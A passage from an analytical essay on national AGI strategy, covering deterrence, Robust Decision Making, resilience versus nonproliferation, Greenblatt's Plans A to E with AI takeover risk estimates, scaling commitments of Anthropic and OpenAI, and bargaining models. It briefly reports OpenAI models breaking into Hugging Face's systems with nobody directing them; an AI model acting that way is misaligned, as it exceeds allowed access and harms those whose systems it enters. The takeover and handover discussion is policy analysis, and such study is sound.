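Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states will be reluctant to open their data centres to foreigners, but may do so if the alternative is constant sabotage. They hope that MAIM can hold for some years, until inspections replace spying as its foundation. Fear of AI itself might also bring states together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game-theoretic model of the race to include risks such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

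Mazarr expects threats of sabotage to encourage secrecy instead of cooperation. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States protect and disperse its own projects and make the rest of society harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. A country can't fully follow both this advice and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage.

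MIRI would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to chip production or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor. In practice this comes close to the halt in the MIRI treaty, whose members could disrupt a project that defied them. Plan A also relies on a threat to destroy data centres. The threat of sabotage is therefore compatible with negotiated limits, and a treaty may need it as a last resort. But the threat is a poor substitute for a treaty, because without agreed limits and inspections each government has to rely on its own spies to judge whether a rival has gone too far.

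It is harder to say whether threats would get governments to negotiate. Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, without either first declaring a policy of sabotage. But a channel for talks commits the two countries to far less than letting foreign inspectors into their data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not do without pressure.

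## The case for actions that work in many futures

Keeping the lead, slowing AI development, halting it and deterring rivals each suit a particular AI trajectory. A government that picks one of these strategies and is wrong about the trajectory may spend years building the wrong things. Supporters of the fifth strategy want to prepare for many futures and stay able to change course.

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and his co-author Feldman argue for policies that work in many futures. They observe that people who prioritize frontier innovation assume breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while people who prioritize spreading American systems abroad often assume the opposite. They describe eight possible worlds and call betting on a single story "tempting but dangerous". According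 to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they still want policymakers to choose a base case, but then test policies against more dangerous alternatives. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise concludes that public agencies cannot depend on one forecast of progress up to 2030.

### Robust Decision Making

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged its combat modellers to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth. This debate led to Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND for using imperfect models to find out when a plan would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the search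 for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

The method goes like this:

1. The parties to a decision state their goals, list what they are unsure about and propose one or more strategies.
2. A computer model works out how each strategy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. Analysts look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
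4. The parties revise the strategies to cope with those conditions, often by adding signposts and hedges, and test them again.
5. They compare what each strategy gains in some futures with what it loses in others.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this as a cycle that continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy. They never have to agree on how likely each future is, and they can leave that debate until the end, when they know which probabilities would change their choice.

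An early study used the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for low-emission technology. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs and generated 1,611 futures. All of them matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions differed up to tenfold by the middle of this century. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology would spread easily without help, but taxes combined with subsidies did only slightly worse. In the other futures the combination did best, and taxes alone did much worse. A computer search for futures that contradicted this conclusion found none.

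*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends this approach for AI. Plans that need an accurate forecast tend to fail because the parties either can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it too much and are unprepared when it is wrong. But while the climate researchers could discard any future that didn't fit fifty years of data, nobody has comparable data on AGI, so a model of its arrival could produce thousands of futures that are all wrong in the same way. For AI, the method is therefore more useful for finding a plan's weaknesses than for proving it has none.

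### A worked example

People can agree on an action while disagreeing about a forecast, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. A government has three options, and AGI will arrive either soon, with probability p, or late. The table shows how good the result of each option would be in either case.

| Action | AGI soon | AGI late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash preparation | 8 | 3 | 6 |
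| Steady capacity-building | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 9 | 8 |

An action's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best action would have. If AGI comes late, for example, crash preparation achieves 3 and waiting, the best action, achieves 9, so crash preparation has a regret of 6. Under the minimax regret rule, a planner picks the action whose largest regret across all the futures considered is smallest, which here is steady building.

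Planners who prefer to use probabilities can calculate expected values instead:

- crash preparation: 3 + 5p
- steady building: 7 − p
- waiting: 9 − 9p

Steady building has the highest expected value whenever p, the chance of early AGI, is between 1/4 and 2/3. An official who puts that chance at 30% and a researcher who puts it at 60% should therefore both support it. Someone at 10% should still prefer to wait, and someone at 80% should still want a crash programme, so including steady building as an option reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

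A weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. If someone adds total mobilisation to the list, worth 14 if AGI comes soon and −5 if it comes late, the largest regrets become 6 for crash preparation, 8 for steady building, and 14 for both waiting and mobilisation, so the rule now picks crash preparation. Lempert and colleagues worried that interested parties would choose the probabilities that suit them. Under minimax regret, those parties can try to choose the list of options instead. Showing the whole table, and the range of p over which each action wins, makes this easier to notice.

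### Which policies depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues apply the same idea to government policy without a numerical model. They recommend some investments whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements if AGI is close or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is not.

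They also suggest that different policies should respond to different evidence:

- Security policy should respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if nobody has released it. A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need access to models before release, and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for innovation should continue at a steady pace, because research programmes, training and computing infrastructure take years to pay off.
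- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, wages and productivity. But governments have to set up unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits in advance. Sudden, widespread automation could also overwhelm this gradual approach.

The advice on innovation works for a range of AGI dates, but it also depends on a contested belief about alignment. Supporters of a halt think that building more capable AI is itself the danger. Someone who shares their view of alignment would want to know which research the government was funding before agreeing that it should continue regardless of when AGI arrives.

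Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessing plans, but they are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because it is hard to specify a threshold in advance, or to know what the right response will be when AI crosses it.

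The same history could support the opposite conclusion, that milestones passed without much response because nobody had promised to respond. Vague thresholds can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments, designed to mimic climate negotiations, in which players had to jointly contribute enough to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold for disaster, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. A fixed trigger for a review, with the response left open, avoids false alarms but does little to assure a rival that any action will follow.

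### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a different version of the strategy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people remaining in control. They think experts will probably never agree about its dangers. They reject probability estimates of catastrophe because forecasters have no record of similar events and no exact model to base them on. Instead, they want policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

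They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They list many measures they consider worthwhile however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They hope people with very different views of AI can agree on these measures.

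They prefer resilience to nonproliferation as a defence against criminals and terrorists. Nonproliferation, as they use the term, includes export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. If weights leak or someone finds a cheaper training method, a society that relied on nonproliferation has little else to protect it. Concentrating the market adds another weakness, because a flaw in one widely used model affects every product built on it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for much the same reason.

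To defend against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on what an attacker needs besides information. A terrorist who gets instructions from an AI model still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which also helps against terrorists who don't use AI.

In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use cybersecurity as a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used these tools too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was rough and that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also note that the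 US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

### The case for nonproliferation

Supporters of nonproliferation note that a terrorist group may need to succeed only once. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers don't have to go through the slow process companies do to adopt AI, so the delay that protects jobs doesn't protect against attacks.

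Defences also take time to build, and the 2026 essay acknowledges that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to secure themselves against a new kind of attack, and for the first six months restrictions keep criminals from getting the model the attack requires. The restrictions cannot replace the security work, but they reduce the time the hospitals are exposed from 24 months to 18.

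Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They think testing models before release could give defenders more time, if governments do it well, and they call chip export controls a modest intervention. But they argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones. A longer delay would require much more intrusive rules, perhaps including government approval for every release.

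The comparison with older security tools is also less reassuring than it was. Those tools find flaws, but a person still has to plan and carry out the attack, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems with nobody directing them. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the essay replies, also argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, which makes it hard to prepare a defence.

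A few months' delay matters more for some harms than for others. After a cyberattack, a hospital can restore its records from backups and improve its security, so resilience deserves most of the effort against cyberattacks. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before society could recover, and according to the MIRI treaty, biological weapons may be much easier to make than to defend against. Withholding the most dangerous biological capabilities is therefore easier to justify than restricting models in general, even if the restriction eventually fails.

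### Who would pay for resilience

Governments and companies have built less resilience than one might expect if it helps in nearly every future. Mengesha explains the shortage as a public-goods problem. Everyone benefits when society can absorb a shock, but the costs fall on whoever slows development or keeps emergency capacity idle. Companies also prefer to stay vague about what they would do in a crisis, because this preserves their bargaining power. Kapoor and Narayanan also blame American government, where resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies.

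The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests a more selfish motive. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal, as accidents are in other complex systems. A country's net gain from AI will then depend on how much it loses to them.

Suppose two countries each gain 10 a year from advanced AI. One starts two years earlier but loses 4 a year to accidents, misuse and disruption, while the other loses only 2. The first is ahead by 12 when the second starts, but the second closes the gap by 2 a year and catches up after six years. So even a country that cares only about winning would have a reason to invest in resilience. This reasoning fails if the first country can turn its two-year start into a permanent advantage, which is what people who expect a fast takeoff fear.

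### Planning for the worst case

Some security analysts would plan mainly for the most dangerous futures. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that events have repeatedly overturned presidents' plans. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's hopes of reducing America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Biden's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind such events, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms they might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether or not they expect much from AI.

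RAND's exercises are one way to prepare. Predd and colleagues give players an acute national crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Girven, writing for the same programme, reports that it ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. These exercises take few resources and don't require anyone to commit to a forecast. Sarma and colleagues write that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones.

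Spending as if the worst case were certain is much more expensive. The maximin rule formalizes this approach by picking the action whose worst result is best. In the example above, the worst results are 3, 6 and 0, so maximin also picks steady building. But suppose nothing helps much if AGI comes soon, so the payoffs in that future are 2 for crash preparation, 1 for steady building and 0 for waiting. Maximin then picks crash preparation, which scores 1 more than steady building if AGI comes soon and 4 less if it comes late. By expected value, crash preparation is best only if p is above 80%. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative for this sort of reason.

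Planners also disagree about what the worst case is. For the MIRI team, it is a superintelligence that nobody controls, which calls for central control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to entrench their own power, and central control would make that easier. Assuming the worst therefore helps planners choose which crises to rehearse, but it doesn't help them decide which of these dangers deserves the stricter laws.

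### When there is no time to adjust

An adaptive plan works only if planners have time to see what is happening and respond. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time to help.

Suppose, in the worked example, that AGI might arrive so soon that steady building would be worth only 1 in that future instead of 6. Its largest regret rises to 7, so minimax regret now picks crash preparation. By expected value, waiting is best if p is below 3/7 (about 43%) and crash preparation is best if p is above it, so steady building is no longer best at any probability. Planners with different forecasts can no longer agree on steady building as a middle option, so they have to argue about the forecast.

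Sarma and colleagues respond that governments should begin immediately and prioritise what they can finish quickly. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes preparing now for a rapid change of policy that would come late in the process but before a crisis. Analysts would work out how advanced AI could help deploy defences and verification quickly, and how rival governments might come to see their interests differently. This requires no immediate change in policy, so sceptics have little reason to object. But it relies on leaders recognising the right moment, and on AI that is capable enough to help and still safe enough to trust.

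### Choices that cannot be hedged

Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise is unlikely to work when a measure helps in one future but does harm in another. For example, open-weight models spread power and let more defenders use AI, but they could also put a dangerous superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Restricting them reduces that risk but concentrates power and lets fewer defenders use AI. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

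The option to restrict releases later is only a partial hedge, because a government can stop future releases but cannot withdraw models that people have already downloaded. A government that starts with restrictions can still lift them, although it will have lost some competition and research in the meantime. This favours caution about the few models with the most dangerous abilities, but it is a poor argument for restricting ordinary models, whose benefits are large and whose misuse society can probably absorb.

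### When an adversary chooses the future

Robust Decision Making was designed for uncertainties such as climate and technology. Adversaries differ because they study the plan and look for its weak points. Suppose a government can protect its power grid against 90% of attacks and its hospitals against 30%, or protect both against 55%. If attackers choose at random and both targets matter equally, the first plan is better because it stops 60% of attacks on average. If attackers can see which target is weaker, they will attack the hospitals, and the second plan is better because it stops 55% of attacks rather than 30%.

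Maximin makes much more sense against an adversary than it did for the arrival date of AGI, because an adversary is trying to bring about the worst case. A planner can use both approaches by looking for actions that work across many dates and speeds, which no rival fully controls, while assuming the worst about where an attacker will strike.

The method can also help an attacker. Its third step lists the conditions under which a plan fails, and its supporters want the parties to discuss that list openly. A government can publish what it has learned about timelines, but it may have to keep secret which hospitals it cannot protect. Outsiders will then find it harder to check whether the plan is as robust as the government claims.

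## Commitments that depend on what others do

Even a plan that suits many AI trajectories may need help from other companies or governments, and planners rarely know in advance how much help they will get. They can prepare a separate plan for each level of cooperation. They can also promise to show restraint if others do, or if AI reaches some dangerous level.

### A ladder of plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans that need progressively less political will. With less will, developers have less time to make AI safe.

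| Plan | Who supports it | Time for safety | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety research during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Urgent alignment work, then a quick handover to AI |
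| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Very little | Getting safety research out of the company's AI and preparing a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

A handover means letting AI systems run AI development, including the work of making their successors safe. Under Plan A, people can take years to decide whether the systems are trustworthy enough for this, while under Plan C the company has to decide within months.

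Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The 7% figure looks optimistic compared with the AI Futures Project's estimates for its own detailed version of Plan A, which imply a risk of 19% to 30%.

Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. An example with invented numbers shows how this could make sense. A campaign that shifts one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, research that cuts the risk under that plan by three points lowers the overall risk by 1.2 points. The answer would change if governments became easier to persuade.

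A company following Plan C also has to choose when to use its lead. If it stops early, its AI assistants will be weaker during those months. Stopping later gives it assistants that can do much more safety research but are more dangerous if they have the wrong goals. The company also has to save some of its lead, because the systems that take over will need time to make their own successors safe.

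Others would start with some of the strictest measures and relax them only if they had to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a slowdown or a halt. American developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. But the pause uses up the American lead, so Washington would have only months to work out whether China was refusing a deal or merely bargaining.

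### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a precaution to an event. In the usual version, a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. People who disagree about timelines can all sign, because the promise requires little until the ability appears. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes an early statement of the idea that also described its main weakness, which is that responsible developers might keep such promises while others ignored them.

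Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

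Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is coherent, but it also means Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice, which should make outsiders cautious about similar promises.

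The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever anyone else does. It follows the stricter recommendations only under certain conditions:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
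- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but it won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic makes no firm promise for the case that matters most in a race, where a close rival goes ahead without safeguards. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. A single careless competitor is enough to leave Anthropic without a firm commitment to pause. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all of them, and it admits it will often lack the information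 to tell which case applies.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

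If OpenAI isn't sure what a rival has done, its own requirements stay in force, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it isn't sure. OpenAI's condition is also easier to check because a release is public, though a rival could use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. If every developer started with good safeguards and kept a promise like OpenAI's, nobody would be the first to lower them. The clause does harm only after some developer releases a model with weak safeguards, because another company can then argue that one more such model adds little to the danger.

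Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators.

### Choosing the trigger

Conditional promises need a condition that people can recognise when it occurs. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Dramatic acceleration means two years of progress in one. If AI systems normally become nine times more effective in a year, counting both compute and algorithms, they would have to become 81 times more effective in a year to meet this condition.

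Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excludes the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which supports the doubts Sarma and colleagues raised about automatic trip wires for governments.

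In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei applies similar reasoning to law. He thinks detailed rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic supported transparency laws that would show when stricter ones were needed. He now wants testing modelled on aviation safety, and says governments may need tougher measures if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material. Lifland thinks such a system would inevitably involve disputed judgements about risk, and would prefer to limit the compute companies use for AI research. Regulators can check compliance with a compute limit without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, although the limit may also slow harmless research.

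### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei sorted his proposals by how much cooperation they need. Anthropic could give outside evaluators the same access as employees without waiting for anyone, and it committed to doing so. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would need cooperation from other companies in democratic countries and legal support from their governments. A global slowdown would need cooperation from authoritarian governments as well. Amodei did not insist on taking the steps in order.

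He had reason to think people at other companies were interested. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not promise to slow down themselves.

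On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related work.

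The direct effect is probably tiny. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the project thinks is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

A waiting period would do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend it. By the project's estimates, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if developers followed the 14-day rule throughout a takeoff, and about two months later if they followed the longer one.

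Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, gaining even one of the extra years Amodei hopes for would require a wait of nearly six months. A company that waited that long by itself would probably lose its lead. All these estimates come from one model of takeoff, so their agreement is weak evidence.

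Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car.

A small step can still matter if others copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, though this is his account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think will impress Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race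 towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

The delay might also persuade rivals that Anthropic would keep a future agreement, which would help if mistrust is the main obstacle to one. But rivals must be able to see that the delay sets Anthropic back. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. The outside evaluators could help settle the matter if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

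A third reader used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, but a joint slowdown that raised it to 90% would be better than either company building quickly. The argument is weak because every leading company can make the same calculation in its own favour, as in Tan's model of mutual overconfidence.

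### The antitrust suit

American companies that try to agree on a slowdown may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs say the coordination took place largely on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint also cites the employees' statement from July.

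The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. The court may well decide that four public statements do not amount to an agreement.

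Whatever the court decides, the suit shows why conditional promises are legally awkward. A company can decide on its own to wait 14 days, but if it offers to wait 90 days provided a competitor does the same, the competitor's acceptance could create an agreement that limits competition. The promise that would slow the race most therefore also carries the most legal risk. Amodei foresaw this problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would make a private agreement unnecessary.

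### How disagreement can help a deal

People can sometimes make a deal because their forecasts differ. Suppose government A thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will reach a certain capability threshold by 2030, and government B thinks the chance is 10%. They discuss limits on B's AI projects that would take effect only if AI reached the threshold by then. If it did, A would gain 10 from the limits and B would lose 10.

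A expects to gain 0.6 × 10 = 6, and B expects to lose 0.1 × 10 = 1. If A pays B anything between 1 and 6 to sign, both expect to benefit. At 3.5, for example, each expects a net gain of 2.5. The payment might take the form of chips or access to a market. The total gain that they expect to share is

10 × (p_A − p_B),

where each p is one side's probability that AI reaches the threshold. If they agreed about the probability, there would be nothing to share. In effect, they are making a bet.

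Limits that took effect immediately would be much harder to negotiate, because B would want at least 10 in return, and A would offer no more than 6 if it saw no use for the limits below the threshold.

B may also distrust the trigger. If it fears a 30% chance of a false alarm if AI does not reach the threshold, its expected cost rises from 1 to 3.7, and a deal is still possible. If it puts that chance above about 56%, no payment satisfies both sides. People who say that dangerous AI is decades away but refuse to sign limits on it may be less sure of their forecast than they say, or they may expect someone to declare the emergency too early.

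Keeping B in the agreement is harder once AI reaches the threshold. B has already been paid and now faces a cost of 10, so it wants to withdraw. A can't solve this by paying later, because B would then demand at least 10, which is all the limits are worth to A. B's promise has to be enforced some other way, such as by a court, the loss of a deposit or, in Plan A, a threat to B's data centres.

### How disagreement can prevent a deal

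In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agreed on its likely result could both do better by dividing the prize accordingly without fighting. One of Fearon's explanations is that each state knows its own strength best and has reason to bluff about it. Another is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain after the balance of power shifts.

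Both problems arise in an AI race. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 1 in total, and two countries can divide them or race for them. There is a chance r that a race ends in disaster and leaves both with nothing. If a country puts its chance of winning at q, it will accept no less than q × (1 − r). A division can satisfy both only if

(q_A + q_B) × (1 − r) ≤ 1.

If each country gives itself a 70% chance of winning and puts the risk of disaster, r, at 10%, each demands 0.63 of the total and no deal is possible. If r is 30%, each demands 0.49 and an equal split satisfies both. A shared fear of AI can therefore make up for overconfidence, but with these numbers an equal split works only if both countries put the risk above about 29%. Each may also hesitate to share its evidence, because evidence that its AI is dangerous often also shows how powerful the AI is.

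Agreements can also fail after both sides have signed. Let r be 20%, and suppose neither country knows who will be ahead when AI reaches the threshold. Each gives itself a 50% chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.4 and both prefer an equal split, worth 0.5. When the threshold arrives, one country turns out to have an 80% chance of winning. Racing is now worth 0.64 to that country, so it wants to leave the agreement.

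A new division could still keep both countries in the agreement. The leader expects 0.64 from a race and the other country expects 0.16, so both do better than racing if the leader's share is between 0.64 and 0.84. An agreement may last longer if its terms can change with the balance of power. But a government will find it hard to tell its citizens that it has promised to accept less if it falls behind.

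To keep its promise to delay while it is ahead, Anthropic would also have to give up its advantage when it was most valuable. Its board can change the policy after consulting the trust that oversees the company, and although Anthropic publishes such changes, no outsider can veto them. The 14-day wait is even less settled, because on 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, and Amodei says only that the company hopes to formalise its recent steps over time.

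### Common ground between the camps

Some researchers have looked for agreement before any bargaining starts. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that to benefit from AI, people need both a way of living alongside it that preserves meaningful control over their lives and a global security arrangement stable enough to let them build that way of living. Each depends on the other, and the researchers hope this framing will turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

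Almost everybody in this debate could accept both aims, but agreeing on them wouldn't settle, for example, whether American superiority would keep the peace or frighten China into taking risks. The aims are more useful as a test for plans. Supporters of a halt would have to explain how people benefit from AI in the meantime, and supporters of keeping the lead would have to explain why their rivals would stay calm.

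A more specific attempt came from two groups with very different forecasts. Before Plan A, the AI Futures Project was best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project explained its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually. The project expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to exceed the limits they had estimated for it.

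The two groups nevertheless published a joint statement in late 2025. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that transparency and auditing are worthwhile, and that governments should learn to track the AI industry and watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became a strong form of AGI, which would not be normal if it arrived soon.

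That last agreement has the same structure as the deal between A and B. The two groups disagree mostly about how likely the event is, and much less about whether it would change everything. Narayanan and Kapoor think the event is unlikely, so they should expect to give up little by accepting limits that apply only after it. Given their worry about concentrated power, they may still object to whoever decides that it has happened.

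## Disagreements about timing, speed and danger

The AI Futures Project could sign a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor without settling whose forecast was right, but a government with one budget has to act on some forecast. Its strategy depends on when it expects AGI, how fast it expects AI to improve afterward, and how likely it thinks AI is to harm the country that builds it. New evidence on all three questions appeared in 2026, much of it in the last three months of the year.

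### When AGI will arrive

Timing matters most to strategies that need long preparation. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China negotiate in 2029, which is too late if AGI arrives in 2028. Chip controls, by contrast, do the most good if AGI arrives before China can supply its own chips. A government that prepares for many futures needs enough time to notice which one is happening.

Forecasts have moved a long way towards the present. Sarma and colleagues collected these central estimates for their review in early 2026:

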